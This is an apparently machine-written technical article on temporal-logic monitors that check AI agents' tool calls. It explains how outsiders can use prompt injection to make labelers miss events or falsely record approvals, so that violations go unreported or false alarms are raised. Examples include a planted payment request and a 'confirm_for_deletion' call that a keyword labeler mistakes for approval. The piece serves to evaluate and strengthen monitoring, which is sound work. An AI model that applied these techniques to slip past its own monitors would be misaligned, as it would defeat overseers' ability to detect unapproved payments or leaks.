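# Benchmark error rates and attacker-caused labeling errors in the monitors of AI agents

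## How a monitor turns an agent's tool calls into labels and verdicts

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as by reading a mailbox, querying a database or moving money. A monitor is a separate program that checks the record of the agent's actions against rules. Some of these rules concern order, such as "no payment before approval". To check them, the monitor uses a component called a labeler, which decides at each step whether a payment or an approval has taken place. A developer can count a labeler's errors on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of test cases. That count may be a poor guide to how often the labeler errs when the agent is in use, because strangers write part of what the labeler reads, and a stranger who would profit from an error can search for text that causes it.

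### Agents, tools and traces

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) describes an agent's run as a loop. The model reads its prompt and generates text. The surrounding software looks in that text for a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments (input values such as a payee and an amount). The tool runs and returns an output, which the software converts to text and appends to the prompt. The model then generates again, and the loop ends when it writes text with no tool call. The trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

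The appending step creates the security problem because it puts instructions and data in the same prompt. A sentence in an email can then affect the model much as an instruction from its user would. Prompt injection means planting text in what an agent reads to change what the agent does.

The resulting harm is often invisible in any single call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two banking runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. Both runs contain the same three calls in the same order: read the inbox, fetch past transactions, send money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account listed in the transaction history. In the attacked run, the inbox holds a planted request for payment, and the money goes to an account number that appears only in that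 email. A filter that inspects only the transfer cannot tell the runs apart, but a monitor that also keeps the earlier calls and their results might.

### An office agent and its two rules

A similar agent might work for an employee of a small company. It reads mail, opens files and web pages, looks up contacts and past transactions, sends mail and makes payments. The company requires the agent to get approval before making any payment and, once it has seen suspicious content, before sending anything outside the company.

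To make these rules checkable, the company first needs atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about one step of a trace. Four are enough here:

- `pay`: the agent makes a payment at this step.
- `approved`: the user gives approval at this step.
- `suspicious`: the agent receives suspicious content at this step.
- `external`: the agent sends something outside the company at this step.

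Temporal logic then adds operators for order. G means "always": G(¬`external`) forbids the agent ever to send anything outside (¬ is "not"). F means "eventually": F(`pay`) requires a payment now or at some later step. O, short for "once", looks backward: O(`approved`) is true at a step if the user has approved at that step or at any earlier one. With → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", the two office rules become

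- G(`pay` → O `approved`)
- G((`external` ∧ O `suspicious`) → O `approved`)

Both rules are loose. A single approval covers every later payment to anyone, and under the second rule an approval counts even if it came before the suspicious content. Kekatos and colleagues recommend tying each approval to an exact payee and amount. That is better practice, but the loose rules are easier to follow by hand.

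### From labels to a verdict

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a monitor that strictly separates labeling from logic. At each step, a labeler reads the agent's inputs and outputs so far and returns the set of atomic propositions that hold. A mechanical procedure then updates the rule using those labels.

The work is split this way because language models recognize single events well but judge sequences badly. In one test of whether models could tell if event B followed event A somewhere in a log, smaller models began to fail once the events were about ten steps apart. Stronger models declined in the same way when the rule was more complicated. In a separate test on agents' logs, giving models correct labels for every step did not reliably help them. Small models that only supplied labels to TRAC did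 at least as well as the largest models judging the whole log alone. The models in that comparison, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

Logicians call the updating procedure progression. It divides a formula into what must hold now and what must hold for the rest of the trace, settles the first part with the current labels and carries the second part forward. The rules are short:

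- An atomic proposition becomes True if the labeler assigned it at this step, and False otherwise.
- G φ becomes (φ progressed) ∧ G φ.
- F φ becomes (φ progressed) ∨ F φ, where ∨ is "or".
- φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", becomes (ψ progressed) ∨ ((φ progressed) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

For "not", "and" and "or", progression simply works on the parts.

TRAC's language looks forward only and has no O. The payment rule has an exact equivalent in it, though: (¬`pay` U `approved`) ∨ G ¬`pay`. Either no payment happens until an approval does, or no payment happens at all. A step in TRAC pairs what the agent receives with what it then does, so an ordinary run looks like this:

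| Step | Agent receives | Agent does | Labels | Formula left over | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request to settle open invoices | reads the inbox | none | unchanged | undecided |
| 2 | mail with a supplier's invoice | looks up the supplier | none | unchanged | undecided |
| 3 | the supplier's contact entry | asks the user for approval | none | unchanged | undecided |
| 4 | the user's "yes" | makes the payment | `approved`, `pay` | True | satisfied |

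At steps 1 to 3 the labeler assigns no labels, so `approved` becomes False and ¬`pay` becomes True. The left half of the formula becomes False ∨ (True ∧ (¬`pay` U `approved`)), which simplifies to the original left half. The right half also stays the same. At step 4 the label `approved` makes the left half True, which makes the whole formula True. If the agent had paid at step 3 without asking, the labeler would have assigned only `pay`, both halves would have been False, and the verdict would have been "violated".

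TRAC's verdict is "satisfied" when the formula has become True, "violated" when it has become False, and "undecided" otherwise. TRAC also stores each step at which the formula changed, so an auditor can see what led to the verdict. The "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts are permanent in the basic version, but a variant resets the rule after each one.

Rules with F are harder to check during a run. Suppose the company also wanted every invoice paid eventually, G(`invoice` → F `pay`). After an invoice arrives, no finite number of steps without a payment makes the formula False, because the payment might still come. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) therefore leaves such rules until the run is over, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) likewise counts an open obligation as a failure only when the session ends. A violation of either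 of the two office rules, by contrast, appears at the step where the agent tries to pay or send, so a monitor placed in front of the tools can block the call before it runs.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labeler is perfect, meaning that it assigns every relevant proposition and no incorrect ones. If TRAC then returns "violated", no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule, and if it returns "satisfied", no continuation can violate it. The guarantee covers only these two verdicts, because TRAC may stay undecided in unusual cases where the outcome is already settled.

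That condition matters because the theorem covers only the rewriting, which is the part least likely to go wrong. The theorem gives no protection if the email at step 2 contains wording that leads the labeler to assign `approved`. The formula then becomes True at step 2, the agent can pay at step 3 without asking anyone, and the verdict stays "satisfied" although every rewriting step was correct. An attacker could cause this without access to the monitor's code, by writing some of the text the labeler reads.

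Alamdari and colleagues tested six language models as labelers when nobody was trying to mislead the models. Accuracy was 77 to 79 percent in a truck-logistics task, 87 to 99 percent in a text-based cooking game and 98 to 99 percent in a simulated science laboratory.

Other monitors rely on similar assumptions. Kamath and colleagues prove that every tool call their system, Agent-C, lets through keeps the trace within the rules, provided that nothing else alters the tools' stored data in the meantime. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes a trusted recorder that captures every tool call. These assumptions about record-keeping are reasonable, but both can hold even when the email being accurately recorded is fraudulent.

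### What labelers read

Labelers differ in how much they depend on outside text. The most rigid ones read typed fields, such as the tool's name, a numeric amount, an account number or a status of success or error. For the office agent, `pay` can mean that the agent called the payment tool. Agent-C relies on labelers of this kind. One of its rules lets a shop's customer-service agent open an order only if the agent has already looked up a customer by email address, the lookup did not return an error, and the order exists and belongs to that customer. Agent-C gets the facts about the order by querying the shop's own records instead of searching the trace.

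Other labelers test whether an argument, an output or a message contains a given string or matches a regular expression. VIGIL reduces each call to typed fields (an action, named arguments, a status and a limited excerpt of the output), then applies plain text matching to the arguments and the output. It uses a language model only to translate written policies into formal rules. AgentLTL also starts from the recorded name, arguments and result of each call, and lets users add their own yes-or-no functions. Elkoussy and Perez use one such function to check that every identifier, file path and number in an agent's answer appeared in some tool output, and they extract these items from the answer with a regular expression.

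The remaining option is to have a language model read free text and judge whether the proposition holds. Alamdari and colleagues do this in their experiments, and some propositions seem hard to label any other way. Their example is a rule that a customer-service agent must greet the customer warmly. The office agent's `suspicious` is similar, because no field in an email records whether it is suspicious. A keyword list would catch some suspicious emails but miss those whose senders avoid the keywords.

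The `approved` label is harder to assign than it looks. Kekatos and colleagues found no approvals in 6,899 recorded runs from AgentDojo, where the user writes a single message at the start and has no later turn in which to approve anything. They then looked at τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent must obtain confirmation before it changes a record. None of its 26 tools was an approval tool either, but in 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs the user gave permission in ordinary words before the agent made a change, so a labeler for such runs has to interpret free text.

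One way around this is to make approval a tool call, as Kamath and colleagues did by adding a tool named `action_confirmed` to τ-bench. This gives the labeler a clean typed event, but the event comes from the agent, which is what a prompt injection targets. A recorded run from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that chain together harmless-looking calls, shows how an agent's own call can be mistaken for approval. The agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes. The keyword labeler of Kekatos and colleagues counts the third call as an approval, and because it precedes the deletion, the monitor raises no alarm.

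### Wrong labels and wrong verdicts

"False negative" and "false positive" mean different things for labels and verdicts. A label is a false negative when the labeler omits it even though the event occurred, and a false positive when the labeler assigns it even though the event did not occur. A verdict is a false negative when the monitor fails to report a real violation, and a false positive when the monitor reports a violation in a run where the agent broke no rule.

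Alamdari and colleagues report the accuracy of their six models' labels, while Li and colleagues report the accuracy of VIGIL's verdicts. In 152 runs, VIGIL missed 3 of the 72 that violated a policy (a false-negative rate of about 4 percent) and flagged 8 of the 80 that did not (a false-positive rate of 10 percent). No fixed formula converts one kind of rate into the other, because the effect of a wrong label depends on where in the trace it falls.

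Kekatos and colleagues found that their own keyword labeler classed some read-only lookups as financial actions, an error they later corrected. If the office agent's labeler had the same defect, it would assign `pay` whenever the agent looked up past transactions. Suppose the agent checks the transaction history in a fifth step, added to the run in the table, to confirm that its payment went through. The `pay` label is a false positive, but the verdict is still right because the user approved at step 4 and the rule is already satisfied. If the same lookup happens at step 2 instead, before the approval, the formula becomes False and the monitor reports a violation, although no money has moved.

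A false negative in the labels can also produce a false positive in the verdict. If the labeler misses the user's "yes" at step 4, the labels include `pay` without a confirmation, and the monitor reports a violation.

Some wrong verdicts involve no wrong label. VIGIL raised one false alarm under a policy against bulk changes to a calendar. The language model that translated the policy dropped the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. VIGIL also missed a violation in which a script wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the integrity check that the policy required in between. Both actions took place inside the script, so the trace contained no separate events to label.

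### What an outsider can write

The attacker of interest is a third party without an account at the company and without access to the agent, the monitor or the tools. This person can send things and publish things. Li and colleagues assume an adversary of this kind who controls the documents an agent reads, and they add control over third-party instruction packages that the agent has installed. The office agent has no such packages, which leaves the following:

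| Part of the trace | Outsider's access |
|---|---|
| Text of incoming mail, including subject lines and attachments | writes it directly |
| Web pages and files from outside that the agent opens | writes them directly |
| Payee, amount, recipient, file name or message text in a tool call | indirect: the agent copies them from what it has read |
| Which tools the agent calls, and in what order | indirect, through prompt injection |
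| The agent's own messages to the user | indirect, through prompt injection |
| Contact and transaction records | none, unless an employee or the agent enters the outsider's details |
| The user's messages | none |
| The recorder's entries for tool name, status and order | none, if the recorder is trustworthy |

An outsider can influence even the labeler in the third row, which reads only typed fields. A stranger can't type into the payee field of the company's payment tool, but the agent can, and in the attacked banking run it entered an account number from a stranger's email. The transfer was well formed. The field's type guarantees that the value is an account number, but doesn't show who supplied it. That requires a record of where the value came from, called its provenance, which many monitors don't keep.

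The agent and the labeler both read an incoming email, and they may react differently. An attacker who wants to steer the agent while avoiding labels that would raise an alarm needs text that influences both. An attacker can also target only the labeler. An email that the agent rightly ignores is still in the trace, and if it causes the labeler to assign `suspicious` or `approved`, it changes the monitor's state.

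## What a benchmark error rate estimates and what an attacker changes

Suppose the company tests its `suspicious` labeler on 200 emails that human reviewers consider suspicious, and the labeler misses 4. The label's false-negative rate is then 2 percent. That may be a fair estimate, but only for mail that resembles the test set.

### Two error rates

The 2 percent is an estimate of the average-case false-negative rate, which is a conditional probability. Let D be the distribution behind the test set, meaning the mix of senders, topics and writing styles from which the company drew its emails. Then

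m = P(the labeler omits `suspicious` | the email is suspicious), for emails drawn from D

The bar means "given that", so harmless emails do not affect m. With 4 misses in 200, a 95 percent confidence interval for m runs from about 0.5 to 5 percent. Testing 20,000 emails would make the interval much narrower, but m would still describe only emails from D.

The error rate under attack starts from tasks. A task is one harm that an attacker wants to cause, such as making the office agent send a contract to an outside address. The attacker gets b attempts at each task, and an attempt might be a single email. An attempt succeeds if the labeler misses the email and the contract still goes out. Then

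A(b) = (tasks with at least one success in b attempts) ÷ (all tasks)

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a formula of the same form for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They point out that the result is a share of goals, not of individual responses. Similarly, m is a share of emails while A(b) is a share of tasks, so even A(1) need not equal m.

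A(b) counts a task only if some attempt gets past the labeler and the harm still happens. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, counts an attack as successful once the detector passes it, whatever the model behind the detector then does. That is a sensible way to compare detectors, but for a monitor, the share of tasks on which some attempt gets past the labeler is only an upper bound on A(b). An email reworded to look innocent may no longer steer the agent, just as a heavily disguised spam advertisement sells less.

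### Causing misses and causing false alarms

Attackers may want false alarms instead of misses. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) defines an integrity attack as one that gets hostile input classified as normal, and an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, of either kind, that the system becomes unusable. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) links availability attacks more closely to false alarms. One of its examples is a merchant who wants an intrusion detector to block customers from reaching a competitor's web store.

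The same researchers also distinguished attackers who corrupt a classifier's training data from attackers who exploit the errors of a finished classifier. The outsider who writes to the office agent is the second kind. In the false-alarm version of such an attack, the attacker sends junk data to trigger alarms. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) calls this data a "red herring", and a decoy has a similar effect on a monitor.

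For a temporal monitor, the integrity and availability categories apply to its verdicts, because a missed label can cause a false alarm. The false-alarm counterpart of the error rate under attack is the share of tasks on which an attacker with b attempts gets the monitor to report a violation that did not happen, and so stops legitimate work. A monitor can do well on one of these rates and badly on the other.

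In 2010 Barreno and colleagues knew of few attacks that caused false alarms in a learned classifier without altering its training data. They suspected that anyone wanting to deny service had easier ways to do it. That reasoning looks weaker for a monitor that reads email from strangers and can halt an agent.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that m understates the risk has four premises:

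1. The benchmark samples inputs that do not react to the labeler.
2. An attacker selects inputs.
3. Among the inputs the attacker could write, some get past the labeler and still do the harm.
4. The attacker can find them within the available attempts.

If all four hold, A(b) can be far higher than m, however carefully the company measured m.

Most benchmarks use inputs that don't change in response to the monitor. Shire and Kim state that their attacker draws from a fixed distribution over six types of injection, gets no feedback and never adapts. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested rules and language-model judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions and describes the results as distributional, not worst-case. Biggio, Fumera and Roli explained in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014) that standard methods such as cross-validation also assume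 that data in operation follow the same distribution as the data collected during design.

The premise fails if the people who built the benchmark searched for inputs that defeat the labeler under test. Their count is then a version of A(b), where b is their own search effort. A collection of attacks optimized against a different labeler is an intermediate case.

Inputs can also drift away from D without an attacker. Yang's rules missed 6.1 percent of dangerous actions in a corpus that developers had used to patch the rules, and 52.9 percent in a held-out corpus from other technical domains. A jump in misses after deployment is therefore not proof of an attack, and m may be wrong even for dangerous actions that no attacker caused.

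Barreno and colleagues model selection as a game. The defender chooses how to train the classifier. The attacker, who may know a good deal about the resulting classifier, then chooses the distribution of inputs it will face, and puts as much weight as possible on inputs that harm the defender. The damage therefore depends on an average over the attacker's distribution rather than over D, the distribution the benchmark used. Not every hostile sender selects inputs this way. Someone who mails the same fraudulent invoice to a million companies hasn't chosen it with this company's labeler in mind, and a benchmark built from recent mass mailings may predict fairly well how often the labeler misses it.

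How common misses are does not determine whether any of them are suitable for an attacker. If m is positive, D contains misses, but they may all be in text that no outsider can write. A benchmark with no misses does not rule out suitable ones, because zero in 300 is compatible with a true rate of 1 percent, and an attacker can write emails that D would almost never produce. For some labels, no suitable misses exist. If `pay` means "the agent called the payment tool", and that tool is the only way to move money, the labeler cannot miss a payment. Labels that depend only on records outsiders can't influence are similar. Even for free text, there may be no email that both achieves a given task and gets past the labeler.

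Whether an attacker can find a monitor's misses depends on feedback and skill. Barreno and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who knows nothing about a classifier might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes. A response such as "request denied" is enough feedback for probing. An outsider writing to the office agent may get no response, which makes misses much harder to find.

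An attacker may not need feedback from the system they eventually target, because attacks developed elsewhere can transfer. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, testers developed new attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's office environment and tried them on other tasks that they had held out. The success rate was 81 percent, compared with 11 percent for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which they weren't designed for. The target was an agent running on a 2024 model, so the rates are out of date, and they don't directly measure how labelers perform.

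*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap in a comparison of defenses. Defenses with low attack success rates against fixed attacks had rates of up to 50 percent once the attacker could observe results and revise the attack. Part of the increase comes from the choice of cases, because the adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability.

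The attacker's skill matters at least as much. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had AI attackers try to make various agents call an unrelated tool in 100 scenarios. Against the most resistant agent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, weaker attacking models succeeded in at most about 3 percent of scenarios within 150 attempts. The strongest attacker succeeded in several times as many. So the fourth premise was nearly false for most of these attackers, and a more capable attacker made it true without any change in the agent. A(b) can rise in the same way while a labeler and its score on a fixed benchmark stay the same.

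### How attempts add up

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in b attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^b

If p is 2 percent, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 51 percent after 35 attempts and 95 percent after 150. An attacker who sends one email a day for about five months is therefore very likely to cause an error that looks rare on a benchmark.

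Real attempts aren't independent, so repeated attempts can be more or less likely to succeed than independence would predict. If a labeler always gives the same answer to the same text, sending it one email 150 times is no better than sending it once. A language model that samples its answers at random can answer the same text differently each time. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to an old model, Llama 2-7B, with no jailbreak. By the stricter of their automated graders, it complied with none of them when it answered each request once. When it answered each request 100 times, at least one answer passed as harmful for half of the requests, although the 100 answers included incoherent and irrelevant ones. A labeler that runs on a randomly sampled model could also mislabel a text if an attacker simply sends it enough times.

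Tasks also differ in difficulty, and an average conceals how much. All three columns below start from a success rate of 2 percent on one attempt:

| Attempts per task | Every task has 2% odds | Odds vary widely between tasks | 2% of tasks always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 35 | 51% | 20% | 2% |
| 150 | 95% | 30% | 2% |

The middle column follows the approach of Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They describe the spread of odds across tasks with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters (here 0.1 and 4.9). For large b this gives

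A(b) ≈ 1 − C × b^(−a)

where a is the first parameter and C is a constant that depends on both. A small a means that many tasks have odds close to zero, so the success rate climbs slowly. In jailbreak tests, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per task to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of under 2 percentage points. The curve assumes an attacker who keeps drawing from the same pool of attempts and learns nothing on the way.

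The equal-odds formula can be far off. On five hijacking tasks, CAISI measured an average success rate of 57 percent for one attempt and 80 percent after 25. If every attempt had a 57 percent chance, at least one of 25 would succeed practically every time. Some of the five tasks must have been much harder than others.

Learning has the opposite effect, because it raises an attacker's odds on later attempts. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attempt fell from 87 percent after 150 attempts to 66 percent at the full budget of up to 320. If every attempt in every scenario had the same odds of success, the share would have fallen to only about 74 percent. If the odds differed between scenarios, it would have stayed higher still, because the easy scenarios fall early. The lower figure is consistent with an attack in which many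 AI agents share what they learn and improve, although with only 100 scenarios some of the gap could be chance. These figures again measure the resistance of an agent, with the developer's separate safety filters switched off, and not the error rate of a labeler.

Finally, an attacker may not be able to keep trying indefinitely. An employee may notice the fortieth strange email from one address, and the company may then block the sender or fix the labeler. The b in A(b) has to be a number of attempts that an attacker could plausibly make before that happens.

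### Why the worst case is still worth measuring

A skeptic could object that the worst-case error rate is useless for choosing between labelers because it is always 100 percent. Any labeler that reads free text will miss something, so an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed.

The skeptic is right about unlimited attempts, at least where the third premise holds. An evaluation can address this by limiting the attempts and reporting the limit. Biggio and colleagues recommend specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge of the classifier and ability to alter its inputs, and A(b) also requires specifying the number of attempts. Rates measured this way vary widely. The seven agents tested by Kurakin and colleagues withstood between 1 and 87 percent of scenarios against the same attacker with 150 attempts.

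One budget may not be enough, because the ranking of attack methods can change with b. Feng and colleagues found that one jailbreak method was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. A single-attempt test would have misidentified which method was more dangerous to a system that an attacker can try repeatedly. Methods given the same number of attempts can also differ in how much computing they use, since some do a lot of it between attempts. It seems best to report A(b) at several budgets and describe the attacker's resources.

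### Adding more detectors

A company worried about a 5 percent miss rate might install three detectors, each with that rate, and raise an alarm if any of them fires. If their errors are independent, all three miss a given email with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If they all miss the same emails, the joint miss rate is still 5 percent. That is the highest it can be on D, because the combination misses an email only when every detector misses it.

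Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the exact relation for two detectors:

P(both miss) = (miss rate of A) × (miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In Yang's measurements, two language-model judges each missed 10.5 percent of the actions they should have stopped. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action about 1.1 percent of the time, but both missed 5.2 percent (29 of 560 actions). Most of that joint rate comes from the covariance. When one judge was paired with a set of pattern-matching rules, the misses were much closer to independent. The predicted joint rate was 1.4 percent, and the measured rate was 1.3 percent (7 of 560).

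Judges' errors overlap partly because some actions are hard for any judge, though Yang could not determine how much of the overlap this explains. Similar models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between models that are individually accurate. Using the two best judges on a benchmark together may therefore be little better than using one.

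None of these figures limits the miss rate once an attacker selects the inputs. If an attacker had Yang's list of 29 jointly missed actions and proposed only those, both judges would miss every one, barring random variation in their answers. An attacker could do the same to the rules and the judge with the 7 actions that both missed. The joint miss rate still can't exceed either detector's own miss rate, but on the attacker's inputs both of those rates are 100 percent. Yang therefore warns against counting near-independence as protection from an attacker who targets the joint misses.

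Extra detectors can still help. An input that evades several detectors at once may be much harder to find, and an attacker with few attempts may never find one. But measuring this effect requires testing the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that attacking each safeguard separately can lead to estimates that are too high or too low, because the input that defeats one is generally not the input that defeats another. In their experiments with seven safeguards, combining separate measurements underestimated the attack success rate against the assembled stack in every comparison precise enough to tell.

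### Accidents and attacks in the same traffic

The office agent's operators may object that attackers cause few of its problems. Most of the suspicious content it receives could be ordinary mass fraud or files mangled by accident. The average-case error rate is the right one to use for these cases, and a rate obtained by professional attackers would misrepresent a normal week.

That is a good reason to keep m, but it doesn't justify reporting only m. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 runs contain an accidental hazard, which does damage whenever the labeler misses it. With a miss rate of 5 percent, the expected number of hazards that get through is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5. Now add 5 runs in which somebody attacks the agent and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 5 × 0.6, or 3, which is six times the expected number of missed hazards, from half as many runs.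 At these rates, attacks would match accidents if only about one run in 12,000 were attacked.

These numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the conclusion. With 1,000 accidental hazards, 50 would get through, and the company should put its effort into ordinary accuracy. The calculation always requires separate error rates for accidents and attacks, and an estimate of how often each occurs.

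The frequency of attacks is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probability for deliberate acts, which security specialists sometimes reject. They argue that probability is the proper way to express the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's intentions, even if those intentions are definite. They concede that the estimates range from fairly good, for vandalism by large crowds, to nearly worthless, for a single operation by a hostile government. They add that once intruders discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. The number of attacked runs may thus depend on A(b), because a monitor that is easy to fool attracts more attacks.

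Averaging the two rates into one would hide the problem again. In the example, the combined rate would be 3.5 failures in about 10,000 runs, or 0.035 percent, which looks excellent. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) proves a related result for calibration, the match between a detector's stated probabilities and actual frequencies. As attacks become rarer, harmless inputs dominate the pooled calibration score, so a good score puts no upper limit on how often the detector confidently labels an attack harmless.

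### When a benchmark overstates the risk

Benchmarks can also overstate the danger, and a lax definition of success is probably the easiest way to do so. Nguyen and colleagues tried translating harmful requests into languages with little training data. The method's success rate was 96 percent when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7 percent when a language model graded whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read the final answers from one of the three target models, and 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. A tester could make the same mistake with a monitor by counting every missed label as a successful attack without checking whether the agent did anything harmful.

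The choice of test inputs can have a similar effect. Shire and Kim found that a detector with a nearly perfect score on ordinary test data flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they had assembled to provoke false alarms. They say that this rate isn't an estimate for deployment. A company whose mail rarely mentions security would see fewer false alarms. Similarly, a benchmark full of old injections will overstate the danger to an agent that ignores them, because the labeler's misses then have no consequences.

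Multiplying the labeler's miss rate by the rate at which the agent obeys injections corrects for this only if the two failures are independent. If the labeler misses 20 percent of injections and the agent obeys 10 percent, the product is 2 percent. But the same email causes both failures. Wording that makes a request look like a routine part of the job could well make both more likely, in which case up to 10 percent of injections would succeed. The true figure could also be close to zero, because the blunt wording that makes the agent obey might be just what the labeler catches.

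## Which labeling errors help an attacker under a given temporal rule

Suppose an attacker wants the office agent to make an unapproved payment without the monitor detecting it. A labeler helps this attacker if it misses the payment or assigns `approved` when nobody has approved anything. Missing a real approval doesn't help, because that error can only raise an extra alarm. Whether a missed label helps the attacker therefore depends on where the proposition appears in the rule.

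### Restricting and permitting labels

To see which errors are useful, first rewrite the rule so that "not" stands only directly in front of propositions. An arrow contains a hidden negation, since φ → ψ means ¬φ ∨ ψ. Standard equivalences then move each negation inward. "Not always φ" is the same as "eventually not φ", so ¬G φ becomes F ¬φ. Likewise ¬O φ becomes H ¬φ, where H means "at this step and every earlier one". The two office rules become

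- G(¬`pay` ∨ O `approved`)
- G(¬`external` ∨ H ¬`suspicious` ∨ O `approved`)

In this form `approved` appears only without a negation, and the other three propositions appear only with one.

The monotonicity lemma compares two traces that are identical except that a proposition p is true at more steps of the second. If p appears in a rule only un-negated, and the first trace satisfies the rule, then the second trace satisfies it too. The proof is by induction on the structure of the rule. It shows that any part of the rule that holds at some step of the first trace also holds at the same step of the second:

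- If the part is p itself, it still holds, because the second trace has p wherever the first does.
- If the part is another proposition, or the negation of one, the two traces agree on it.
- If the part is φ ∧ ψ or φ ∨ ψ, whichever of φ and ψ held in the first trace also hold in the second, by the induction hypothesis.
- If the part is G φ or H φ, then φ held at every step in some range, and it still holds at each of them.
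- If the part is F φ, O φ or φ U ψ, it held because of particular steps, and the same steps serve in the second trace.

The proof has no case for the negation of a larger formula, because the rewriting has removed all such negations. By a mirror-image lemma, if a proposition appears only negated, making it true at more steps can't turn a violation into satisfaction. Both lemmas also apply to verdicts during a run, because "violated" means that every continuation breaks the rule, and the lemmas hold for each continuation separately.

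A label is permitting if its proposition appears only un-negated in the rule, and restricting if it appears only negated. A violation can stay hidden only if the labeler falsely assigned a permitting label or missed a restricting one. If it made only the opposite errors, correcting them would add permitting labels and remove restricting ones, so a run that passed would still pass. Likewise, a false alarm can occur only if the labeler missed a permitting label or falsely assigned a restricting one.

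The table applies this to three common kinds of rule. An absence rule forbids an event, here `leak` (the agent discloses confidential data). A precedence rule requires one event to come before another. A response rule requires one event to follow another, here `paid` (confirmation that the invoice has been settled) after `invoice`.

| Rule | Proposition | Kind of label | Error that hides a violation | Error that raises a false alarm |
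|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence: G(¬`leak`) | `leak` | restricting | missed `leak` | false `leak` |
| Precedence: G(`pay` → O `approved`) | `pay` | restricting | missed `pay` | false `pay` |
| | `approved` | permitting | false `approved` | missed `approved` |
| Response: G(`invoice` → F `paid`) | `invoice` | restricting | missed `invoice` | false `invoice` |
| | `paid` | permitting | false `paid` | missed `paid` |

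For the response rule, both kinds of wrong verdict can appear only at the end of the session.

Some propositions are both restricting and permitting. If the company used `pay` in place of `paid` and enforced the last two rules together, `pay` would appear negated in one and un-negated in the other. We can analyze this case by giving the two appearances separate names and applying the lemma to each. A missed `pay` helps to hide an unapproved payment, but it can also make an invoice look unpaid. Since one labeler supplies both appearances, the same error has both effects. This constrains the attacker only weakly here, because the alarm about the invoice comes only after the money has gone.

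### What a benchmark of missed events leaves out

A natural test of a security monitor, counting how many harmful events the labeler misses, measures only one of the two errors that can hide a violation. For the office agent, these events would be payments, outgoing files and suspicious emails, which all have restricting labels. The test doesn't measure false `approved` labels, which occur only at steps where nobody approved anything.

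Adding real approvals to the benchmark doesn't fix this. A labeler that assigned `approved` at every step would get a perfect score on a test containing only real approvals, and under the payment rule its monitor would never report a violation. The test needs messages that contain no approval, especially ones that could be mistaken for one, such as a refusal, an approval of something else, or a supplier's statement that the finance department has already agreed.

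The usual vocabulary makes the gap easy to overlook, because in most detection work a false positive is a nuisance and a miss is a danger, while for a permitting label the reverse is true. A developer who hears complaints that the agent keeps asking for approvals it already has may loosen the `approved` labeler, which reduces misses and stops the complaints but makes false approvals more common. The same risk applies to any permitting label that depends on text an outsider can write. For example, a planted account number might trigger a label for payees the company already knows.

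Overall accuracy is not a much better guide, because it combines both kinds of error on both kinds of label. A labeler that is right at 99 percent of steps could still produce one false `approved` in a hundred steps, which may be enough for the attack to succeed.

### How many labels an attacker has to change

A label change adds or removes one proposition at one step. For a run that violates a rule, let h be the smallest number of label changes that stops the monitor from reporting the violation. For a run that complies, let a be the smallest number of label changes that makes the monitor report a violation.

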